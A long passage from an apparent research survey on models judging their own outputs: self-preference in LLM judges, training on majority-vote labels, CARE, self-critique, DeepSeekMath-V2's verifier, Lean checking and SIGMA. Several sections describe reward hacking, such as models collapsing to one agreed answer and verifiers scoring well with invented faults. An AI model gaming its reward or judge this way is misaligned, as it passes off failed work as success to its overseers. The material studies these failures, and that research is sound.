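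Six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, and lower scores to the others, than they gave to unlabelled selections. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of the others. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "self" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

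A shift of this size could change which answers pass a filter with a fixed threshold. When asked to score "your answer", the model might accept some answers that it would reject if asked to score "this answer". Chae and colleagues did not test questions with known answers, so the number of additional false acceptances is unknown.

### What each remedy can fix

A developer can hide authorship just by leaving the author out of the prompt. This removes the effect of labels, but not a preference that the judge forms from the text, like the one that persisted in some of the larger models. It also doesn't help with errors that the judge can't detect.

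Having the model check its answer in a new request addresses the blind spot. Tsui's results suggest that this helps a lot when the model knows enough to spot the error, but does little for the natural errors of small models. Training on examples of self-correction has a similar limit, because it teaches the model to use what it already knows.

A different model can catch errors that the generator misses, if it doesn't make the same ones. It also isn't judging its own answers, so it can't overrate them for being its own, although models from the same family may still overrate one another. Extra copies of the same model are a poor substitute. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's GSM8K answers over two rounds. This used nine responses per question and got 83.0 per cent of the questions right, while a majority vote over nine independent responses got 88.2 per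 cent.

Only outside information can expose an error that every available model shares. This information can come from an answer key, as in Huang and colleagues' first experiment, from running a program, or from people. Human judgments can also be used to train a dedicated checker. Tyen and colleagues trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 on marked errors from four types of puzzle and tested it on a fifth, rotating through all five. It located errors better than the larger version in four of the five cases, but its accuracy never exceeded 38 per cent. In their simulations, a checker had to be about 60 to 70 per cent accurate before the repairs it prompted clearly outweighed the right answers it spoiled.

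## Repeated training on a model's own majority answer

Lee and Liang filtered a model's answers and trained on the result only once. Developers can also repeat the loop hundreds of times, so that each update changes both the answers and the labels for the next update. The most studied version replaces the judge with a vote. The model's most frequent final answer becomes the label, as in self-consistency filtering, and reinforcement learning rewards every answer that matches it.

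This vote measures agreement without a written critique, since no judge checks the reasoning for mistakes. But the majority label is still a form of self-approval, so training on it can likewise reinforce the model's own mistakes. Voting is simple enough to repeat for a thousand updates and to analyse mathematically, so it shows clearly what repeated self-approval can do.

### One update when the majority is wrong

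Suppose the model answers a question 16 times. Nine answers share one wrong result, five are right, and two give other wrong results. The nine receive a reward of 1 and the other seven a reward of 0.

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each reward with the others in the group. As Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is called the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here the average is 9/16, or 0.5625, and the standard deviation is √(0.5625 × 0.4375), or about 0.496.

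| Result | Answers | Advantage with the majority label | Advantage with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong result | 9 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Right result | 5 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| Other wrong results | 2 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

The update makes the shared error more likely and the right answer less likely, whereas training on the true label would do the opposite. The next 16 answers will probably contain the error more often, which makes the majority answer harder to change.

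He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where this leads. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training ran to its optimum with that label fixed and a penalty of strength β for drifting, the probability would become

p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the wrong answer's share would grow from 56 to 78 per cent. A real update produces only part of that increase. But if the majority answer stays the same and every update increases its share, that share approaches 100 per cent, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers call this process sharpening.

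Sharpening helps when the majority is right. A model that gives the correct answer nine times out of 16 can learn to give it nearly every time. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, to see how often training changes the preferred answer. They rewarded the model for confidence in its output, which also causes sharpening. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the initial preference. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

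### Early gains and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared training on majority labels with training on true answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 answers per question and tested it on separate contest problems. When the training questions came from MATH (12,000 problems) or from 919 past AIME problems, the best score with majority labels was about the same as with true answers, and roughly double the untrained model's score.

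On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply. Peak accuracy was about 75 per cent of the final score from training with true answers. Each update used 16 questions, so the decline began before the model had seen the whole set once. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

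After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, because answers that all agree earn the maximum reward.

He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings for five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. Majority voting declined more slowly than most of the other rewards. A reward that multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens led to ever shorter answers, and rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetitive text.

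Wang and colleagues traced the collapse to wrong labels. Training stayed stable when they excluded questions whose majority answer was wrong. When they kept those questions, label accuracy kept falling before performance dropped sharply.

### Fixed labels, smaller sets and easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues also tested labels that did not change during training. They took one majority vote from the untrained model on each question and stored the results. Training on these fixed labels was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the updated labels had at their peak. Fixed labels may be wrong, but a model that gave the same answer to every question would disagree with most of them and lose its reward.

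Stopping early also avoids the collapse, although it requires some known answers. Answers to 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on all the tests. Another option is to train on easier questions, which can be identified without true answers by their larger majorities. After three passes through the third of DAPO with the largest majorities, the model had not collapsed and did about as well as one trained on the full set with true answers.

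The number of questions also affects stability. He and colleagues ran 600 updates on question sets of different sizes. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 questions, but the model consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. When they deliberately trained the model on 32 questions for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, its scores on other contest problems still improved, so an early gain is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

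Performance can rise and then fall even without a vote or a reward. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They fit a model to noisy data, then repeatedly fit a new model to the previous one's predictions on fresh inputs. Each round removes some of the original noise but also loses some of the real pattern.

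In the simplest case analysed, the share of the pattern that survives t rounds after the initial fit is (s / (s + τ)) to the power t + 1, where s is the strength of the pattern and τ is the ratio of parameters to examples, minus one. With s = 25 and twice as many parameters as examples, 96 per cent of the pattern survives the initial fit and 65 per cent remains after ten more rounds. The error inherited from the noisy data halves in each round, so early rounds can reduce the total error, while later ones increase it. This calculation shows one way repeated training could fail, but language models are far more complicated, so it can't be used to predict when their training will fail.

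### Harder questions and false majorities

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) measured how often the majority answer was wrong on three sets of mathematics problems. The error rate rose sharply with difficulty, so majority labels are least reliable on the questions where a model has the most to learn.

Some methods seek out such questions. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model writes questions and another learns from its own majority answers to them. According to He and colleagues, the question writer earns the most reward when the other copy is about 50 per cent confident. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the accuracy of the majority labels, measured against a stronger model, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent by the third. The questions also became harder, so this drop does not prove that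 the model became worse at answering.

A successor, *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), gives the question writer a few human examples and selects questions of medium difficulty. Label accuracy rose, however, over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), even as the questions became harder. That method selects the pseudo-labelled questions the model is most certain about.

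Liao and colleagues instead add outside information to the vote. A verifier model reads each answer and writes a short program to recalculate the result. If the program's output matches the answer, that answer counts as several votes, such as five. In the 16-answer example, suppose the programs confirm three of the five right answers and one of the nine wrong ones. The right result then gets 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 votes and the wrong one gets 5 + 8 = 13, so the label changes.

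The researchers trained small models on the test questions, without the answers. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved when either the model being trained or a separate 1.5-billion-parameter coding model wrote the programs.

| Model | Untrained | Majority vote | Programs by the same model | Programs by the coding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
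| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

Tool checks improved every score, although some of the differences are small for a 30-problem test. Qwen3-4B's initial score of zero probably reflects the limit of 2,560 tokens per answer, so part of its improvement may come from learning to finish within that limit.

The coding model's verdicts on the answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were only 73 per cent accurate, and giving extra votes to confirmed answers worked better than discarding the unconfirmed ones. Checks by a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters lowered the average score on three tests from 15.7 to 14.3 per cent. This verifier's programs often just printed the answer they were supposed to check, which adds no evidence because the program does no calculation of its own.

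Training on the majority vote alone lowered a small Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while checks with a logic solver raised it to 78.5 per cent.

### Buying true labels for a fifth of the questions

When no tool can check the answers, a developer can still pay for some true labels. CARE (Correction-Aware Reliability Estimation), which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, selects the questions for which a true label would change the update most. They measure this change with the corrective advantage gap, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between each answer's true-label advantage and its majority-label advantage.

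In the 16-answer example, the gap is about 7.5, close to the maximum of 8. If the majority were right, the gap would be zero and the label would be wasted. If all 16 answers were wrong, the gap would be 4. The true label would then cancel a harmful update but teach the model nothing, because no answer would be rewarded. The most valuable labels are for questions where the majority is wrong but many of the other answers are right.

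The developer cannot calculate the gap without already having the true label, so CARE predicts it during training:

1. The model answers each question in a batch several times, and a program finds the majority answer.
2. A small classifier estimates the chance that this answer is right. It uses the split of the votes, the lengths of the answers and the model's internal activity.
3. The most reliable questions keep their majority labels, with a smaller effect on training when the estimated chance is lower.
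4. For the remaining questions, a second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are right, which determines the expected gap. The developer buys true labels for the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to 20 per cent of all questions.
5. The program discards the rest. The model trains on the selected questions, and both classifiers learn from the new true labels.

Wang and colleagues tested CARE on DAPO and took the purchased labels from its answer key. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, in per cent. In the random-labels column, the other 80 per cent of questions keep their majority labels.

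| Qwen3 base model | Untrained | No true labels | 20% true labels, random | 20% true labels, CARE | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

With a fifth of the true labels, CARE closed 71, 55 and 88 per cent of the performance gap between training with no true labels and training with all of them, for the smallest, middle and largest models respectively. With 40 per cent of the labels, the smallest model performed as well as it did when trained on all of them.

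Labelling random questions made little difference, because the wrong majority labels on other questions stayed in the training set. Even when the researchers used the answer key to choose the questions with the largest gaps but kept all the other majority labels, the averages were only 22.8, 35.0 and 39.5 per cent. CARE's advantage therefore seems to depend on discarding doubtful labels as well as on choosing the right questions to label.

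These scores may understate the danger of training without true labels. Wang and colleagues define their goal as the performance of the best version saved during training, so a collapse after the peak would not count.

### Written verdicts as the training signal

A model can also judge each answer in writing, and training can use those judgments repeatedly, as Yuan and colleagues did in 2024 with self-rewarding language models. According to *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model judges its own outputs in each round to produce preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) lists self-reflection among the more recent methods, alongside several kinds of voting.

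He et al. used a model's own verdicts as the reward on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. The reward's accuracy dropped after about 200 updates, as the model began to exploit the judge, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. Meanwhile, the share of correct solutions kept rising.

On Countdown, an instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from just over 60 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The base version learned with only one of two checking prompts. Countdown is a favourable case because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic.

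Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested written critiques in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is lying. Gemma 3 models wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and critiqued every solution 16 times, ending each critique with a verdict. In the main setup, a solution counted as good if at least 60 per cent of its verdicts were positive, and bad if at least 60 per cent were negative. Training then made the good solutions more likely relative to the bad ones.

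The models trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| One round with true labels | 46.6% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with true labels | 53.2% |

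Each round of self-judgment improved accuracy by less than the one before, and three rounds did not match one round with true labels. Accuracy did not collapse, but three rounds are far fewer than the hundreds of updates in the voting experiments.

The judge improved along with the generator. Given 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model approved 26 right ones and 21 wrong ones. After one round of training, it approved 31 right ones and 9 wrong ones, which raised its precision from 55 to 78 per cent. Training on approved answers therefore doesn't always make a judge more lenient towards errors. But these puzzles were used in training, so the judge may do worse on new ones.

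The 1-billion-parameter model approved 16 right solutions and 15 wrong ones, so its judgments were almost useless. Training on them raised its accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and accuracy fell when the thresholds were less strict.

Qi and colleagues also had the models use the critiques to revise rejected solutions. They then trained the models on pairs, each made up of a rejected solution and a revised version that passed the check. In a sample of 100 solutions, one revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong answers but made 12 right ones wrong. The smallest model made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. The table compares results, in per cent, after one round of training, using the best of four verdict thresholds.

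| Gemma 3 model | Untrained | Verdicts only | Critique and revision | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The largest model's critiques were nearly as useful as true labels. But self-judgment, like voting, seems to work mainly by sharpening, which makes the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. After three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model solved far more puzzles on a single attempt, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent.

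The gains were also much smaller outside these puzzles. Training the same model on its verdicts about 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which includes proofs and open-ended science questions, raised its score on the MATH500 test only from 75.8 to 77.4 per cent. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, but they could not rule out that the training questions differed too much from the test.

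## How DeepSeekMath-V2 moved from expert to automatic grading

A judge that can't tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning is least useful for proofs, because a proof often has no final answer that a program could compare or count and must be graded on its reasoning. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical language. As Shao, Luo and colleagues explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the model's training began with grades from mathematicians, but in the last two rounds its own grades replaced them entirely.

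### Learning to grade from experts

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample with this rubric:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, but with minor errors or omitted details |
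| 0 | Fatal errors or severe gaps |

A proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result to score 1. This rule denies full marks to proofs that rest on invented references, which the UQ validators sometimes accept.

Suppose the problem is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. A proof factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1) and states that at least one of these consecutive numbers is even. It then correctly states that the product is also a multiple of 3, but omits the reason, which is that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. An expert might therefore give the proof 0.5.

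The researchers used the graded proofs to train a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a proof, writes a critique, and ends with a score. They trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. For the proof above, the verifier earns 1 if it answers 0.5, and 0.5 if it answers 0 or 1. A response in the wrong format earns nothing.

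### Correct scores with invented faults

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can earn it with a wrong critique. It could mark the factorisation of n³ − n as incorrect, give the proof 0.5, and still receive the full reward. A generator that revised its proof in response would change a correct step and leave the real gap unfixed.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. A critique gets 0 if all the faults it reports are invented, 0.5 if only some are invented or if the faults are real but the score doesn't match them, and 1 otherwise.

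The researchers then trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by this rating. The false claim about the factorisation now gets a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. They also trained the same model to do meta-verification, so it can both write critiques and check them.

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and its ratings were also part of the training reward, so some of the increase may come from critiques that earn higher ratings without being more accurate. Ratings by mathematicians would be better evidence that the critiques improved.

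Meta-verification also does not catch faults that the verifier misses. Under its prompt, a critique that finds no errors counts as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's score penalises a false acceptance.

Later work measured how often models reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had already analysed. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but this fell to 55.1 per cent when a rejection counted only if the critique matched the experts' analysis. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points.

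Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, with and without a reward for good reasons. The version rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3 per cent of invalid proofs. The version also rewarded for its reasons rejected 72.1 per cent, and it accepted valid proofs about as often. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference comes from very few of them. Unlike DeepSeek's reward, theirs compared each critique with an expert's analysis, so it could penalise missed faults.

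### Rewarding an honest self-critique

The generator starts as a copy of the verifier, and further training rewards it for proofs that the verifier scores highly. Shao and colleagues found that when a generator wrote a proof and graded it in the same response, it tended to mark the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. This tendency resembles the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured.

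To change this, the researchers had the generator follow each proof with a self-critique and a score, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × q

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and q is the meta-verification rating of the self-critique. The table applies this to the proof about n³ − n, assuming the verifier gives it 0.5.

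| Self-critique | Own score (s′) | Rating (q) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the reason for divisibility by 3 is missing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| Reports no faults | 1 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| Claims that the factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 + 0 = 0.38 |

The generator earns 0.12 more reward for admitting the gap than for denying it, and it earns the least for inventing a fault. If the proof had a fatal error, the generator would earn 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for denying it. The generator earns the most by fixing the proof, since a complete proof with an accurate self-critique earns 1.

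The score s comes from the verifier, however, not from ground truth. If the verifier misses the gap and gives the proof 1, a self-critique that reports no faults receives the full reward of 1, while one that reports the gap and gives the proof 0.5 receives at most 0.88. Because the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, it encourages honesty only about flaws that the verifier detects.

### The automatic labelling rule

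As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and the verifier needed new graded proofs to keep up. At first, the researchers showed human graders several of the verifier's critiques to speed up their work. They noticed that confirming a reported fault was easier than finding one, which made it possible to automate the grading:

1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the model runs m meta-checks. The critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
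3. A program looks at the critiques that give the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the label.
4. If none of the critiques reports a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

The paper does not give the values of n, m and k. Suppose they are 8, 5 and 2. Of eight critiques of the proof about n³ − n, five score it 1 and three score it 0.5. Two of those three point out the missing reason, and most of their meta-checks confirm the gap. The third claims an error in the factorisation, but its meta-checks do not confirm the error. Two valid critiques are enough, so the label is 0.5. A majority vote of the eight scores would have given 1.

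If only one critique had found the gap, the researchers would have discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. If no critique had found it, the proof would have been labelled 1. Suppose each critique has a 20 per cent chance of finding a real flaw, the critiques err independently, and the meta-checks make no mistakes. With the same values of n and k, the flawed proof gets the right label about half the time, and the researchers discard it or consult an expert about a third of the time. In the remaining 17 per cent of cases, it enters the training set labelled as a perfect proof.

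With 64 independent critiques, the chance that all of them miss the flaw would be less than one in a million. But more critiques won't help if the verifier has a misconception that makes it miss the flaw. The meta-checks won't help either, because the model runs them only on critiques that report a fault. The flawed proof then gets a label of 1, which trains the verifier to approve the same error. From the second round of training, the verifier also starts from a model trained both to write and to grade proofs, so the two roles may share such misconceptions.

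Results in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) support the design of the rule. Majority voting hardly improved the grading of proofs, because most checks miss a subtle error. Rejecting a proof as soon as any check found a flaw worked much better. GPT-5-mini checked each whole proof and then progressively smaller parts of it. The share of wrong proofs it caught rose from about 66 per cent with a single check to 82 per cent, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92 to 85 per cent. Meta-checks could reduce that loss by removing unfounded objections.

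*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) tested whether judging a proposed error is easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation of right from wrong would score 1.

They also built a filter that first searches the whole proof and its parts for possible errors, then checks each one. When set to reject at most 5 per cent of valid proofs, the filter caught 58 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 36 per cent for repeated votes on the whole proof on the same problems.

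### Evidence for agreement with experts

Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They do not report how many labels they checked, how often the experts agreed, or how many proofs labelled 1 were flawed. Without the last figure, nobody outside the company can calculate the precision of the labels that replaced the human grades.

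Experts make mistakes too, so a single rate of agreement with them would not be enough to show how accurate automatic grading is. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed proofs that human graders had given full marks but a model had rejected.

| Model | Cases reviewed | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
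| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

When a strong model disagreed with the graders in this way, the proof usually did contain an error, whereas the weakest model was usually wrong when it disagreed. Interpreting DeepSeek's agreement with experts would require a similar review of the disagreements, including the proofs that the model accepted and the experts rejected.

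### Results by expert and automatic grading

The competition results give indirect evidence, because people graded many of them.

| Test | Problems | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit for another |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 12 | Experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
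| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |
| DeepSeek's own set, at the level of a Chinese high-school contest | 91 | The model's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five topics |
| IMO 2024 shortlist | 31 | The model's verifier | Scores rose with repeated revision |

The two olympiad results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on the Putnam was 90. On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts graded only DeepSeekMath-V2. The other models' scores came from an earlier study, so differences in how strictly the graders marked may affect the comparison.

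For each problem in the three contests, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, for a total of 4,096 critiques before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded only the proof with the highest score. The results therefore show what the generator and verifier can achieve together using a lot of compute, rather than how often a single proof is right.

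The model fully solved 20 of the 24 contest problems, and each of those 20 proofs passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is the paper's best evidence that the verifier's approval indicates a correct proof, but 24 problems is a small sample, and the labels used in training may have come from far fewer checks. Even 64 checks can miss a well-hidden error. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of noticing it, the proof would pass all 64 about 53 per cent of the time.

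The results graded by the model's verifier are weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs that this verifier scores highly, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, so the comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2. On the shortlist problems, the researchers ran 32 separate attempts at each problem and picked the proof that the generator itself had scored highest. The verifier scored these proofs well above the average attempt. This shows that the generator had learned to predict the verifier's score, but both could be wrong about the same proof.

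### Formal proof checkers as an outside check

A formal proof checker such as Lean provides the independent check that DeepSeek's labelling rule lacks. It applies fixed logical rules to every step, so it can't make the same reasoning mistake as the model that wrote the proof. Translating a proof into Lean had usually been too laborious to be practical, but by late 2026 AI had made it much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as remarkably good at proving theorems both formally and informally, but warns that rushing to formalise everything could do lasting damage.

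In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as the mathematics blog Xena reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

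As with the Erdős problems, the formal statement may not match the intended theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it has no valid proof. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong claim.

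Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena discusses, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem posed in 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture itself. Lean has also checked only part of OpenAI's six papers of December 2026 on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers' broader results include that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

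Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem can take a lot of work. The Xena blog describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions written by AI. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. *FaithSieve* (2026) automates part of this work for grading. It divides an ordinary-language proof into steps, gathers formal evidence about them, and scores how faithfully each formal statement represents the original.

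Natural-language grading also remains useful for proofs that nobody has formalised, including those in more than half of OpenAI's manuscripts. Nie, Ye and colleagues used their method, without a formal checker, to review 11 OpenAI preprints. It found mistakes in every preprint, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after corrections.

Such grading can also be precise enough to select research proofs. In *QED* (2026), a verifier based on GPT-5.5 checked 214 candidate proofs from 18 research projects and accepted 17, and experts agreed with every acceptance. Its precision was far higher than that of the o3 pipeline in UQ, but with only 17 cases, a true error rate of up to about 16 per cent among accepted proofs is still plausible. *QED* does not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so the verifier's recall is unknown.

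By contrast, GPT-5.5 accepted 27 per cent of the invalid proofs that Kong and colleagues collected. They had selected plausible proofs on which repeated checks disagreed, so their test is harder than ordinary filtering. It may be closer to the later rounds of DeepSeek's training, when the generator had already learned to avoid the faults that its verifier could easily find.

Formal checking could help measure the errors in those later rounds. If researchers translated a sample of the proofs labelled 1 into Lean, each success would confirm that a correct version of the argument exists. An expert would still have to examine the failures, because valid proofs can be hard to formalise too. Even a successful translation might fill a gap for which the original proof should have lost half a mark. Lean would not detect the gap, because it checks only the formal version.

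## Judging conduct against written principles in SIGMA

A proof is valid or invalid even if nobody can tell which, but alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often has no such fact to check. For example, reasonable people may disagree about how far an assistant should help with a risky request. Developers can write down principles and have the model judge its own answers against them. This allows another kind of self-confirmation, because a model that misreads a principle when it answers may misread it the same way when it judges.

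### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Anthropic used written principles this way in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. When prompted to critique its answer, the model wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When prompted to revise the answer, it advised against hacking.

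The model revised its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. No step rejected bad revisions, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

Accurate critiques may not have been necessary. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the critique and requested a revision directly, as scored by a model trained on human judgments. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. A later stage of training used AI preference labels.

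### One model in every role

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) at Apple and Johns Hopkins University gave the model much more of the work. Qwen3.6-27B designed the tasks, wrote the rubrics, checked both, answered the tasks and graded the answers.

People supplied the prompts that run the procedure, a list of 12 subject areas, and descriptions of three sources of failure: malicious users, outside material with planted instructions, and the model's own misaligned goals. They also supplied eight principles, adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). These include not undermining human oversight, staying within authorised limits and not refusing ordinary requests over far-fetched risks. When principles conflict, safety comes before ethics, and ethics before helpfulness.

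The procedure has four steps:

1. The model invents broad situations that could lead to good or bad conduct. A separate request to the same model removes unsuitable and repetitive ones, leaving 935.
2. In eight separate runs per situation, the model writes a pair of tasks, each with a rubric.
3. The model checks the pair. If the pair fails, the model receives an explanation and can revise it, up to a fixed number of submissions.
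4. The model answers the accepted tasks and grades the answers, which the researchers use for training.

The final set has 7,137 pairs, or 95 per cent of the 7,480 possible from eight runs for each of 935 situations. The checks therefore led mainly to revisions and seldom kept a situation out of the training set.

### Two requests that differ in one fact

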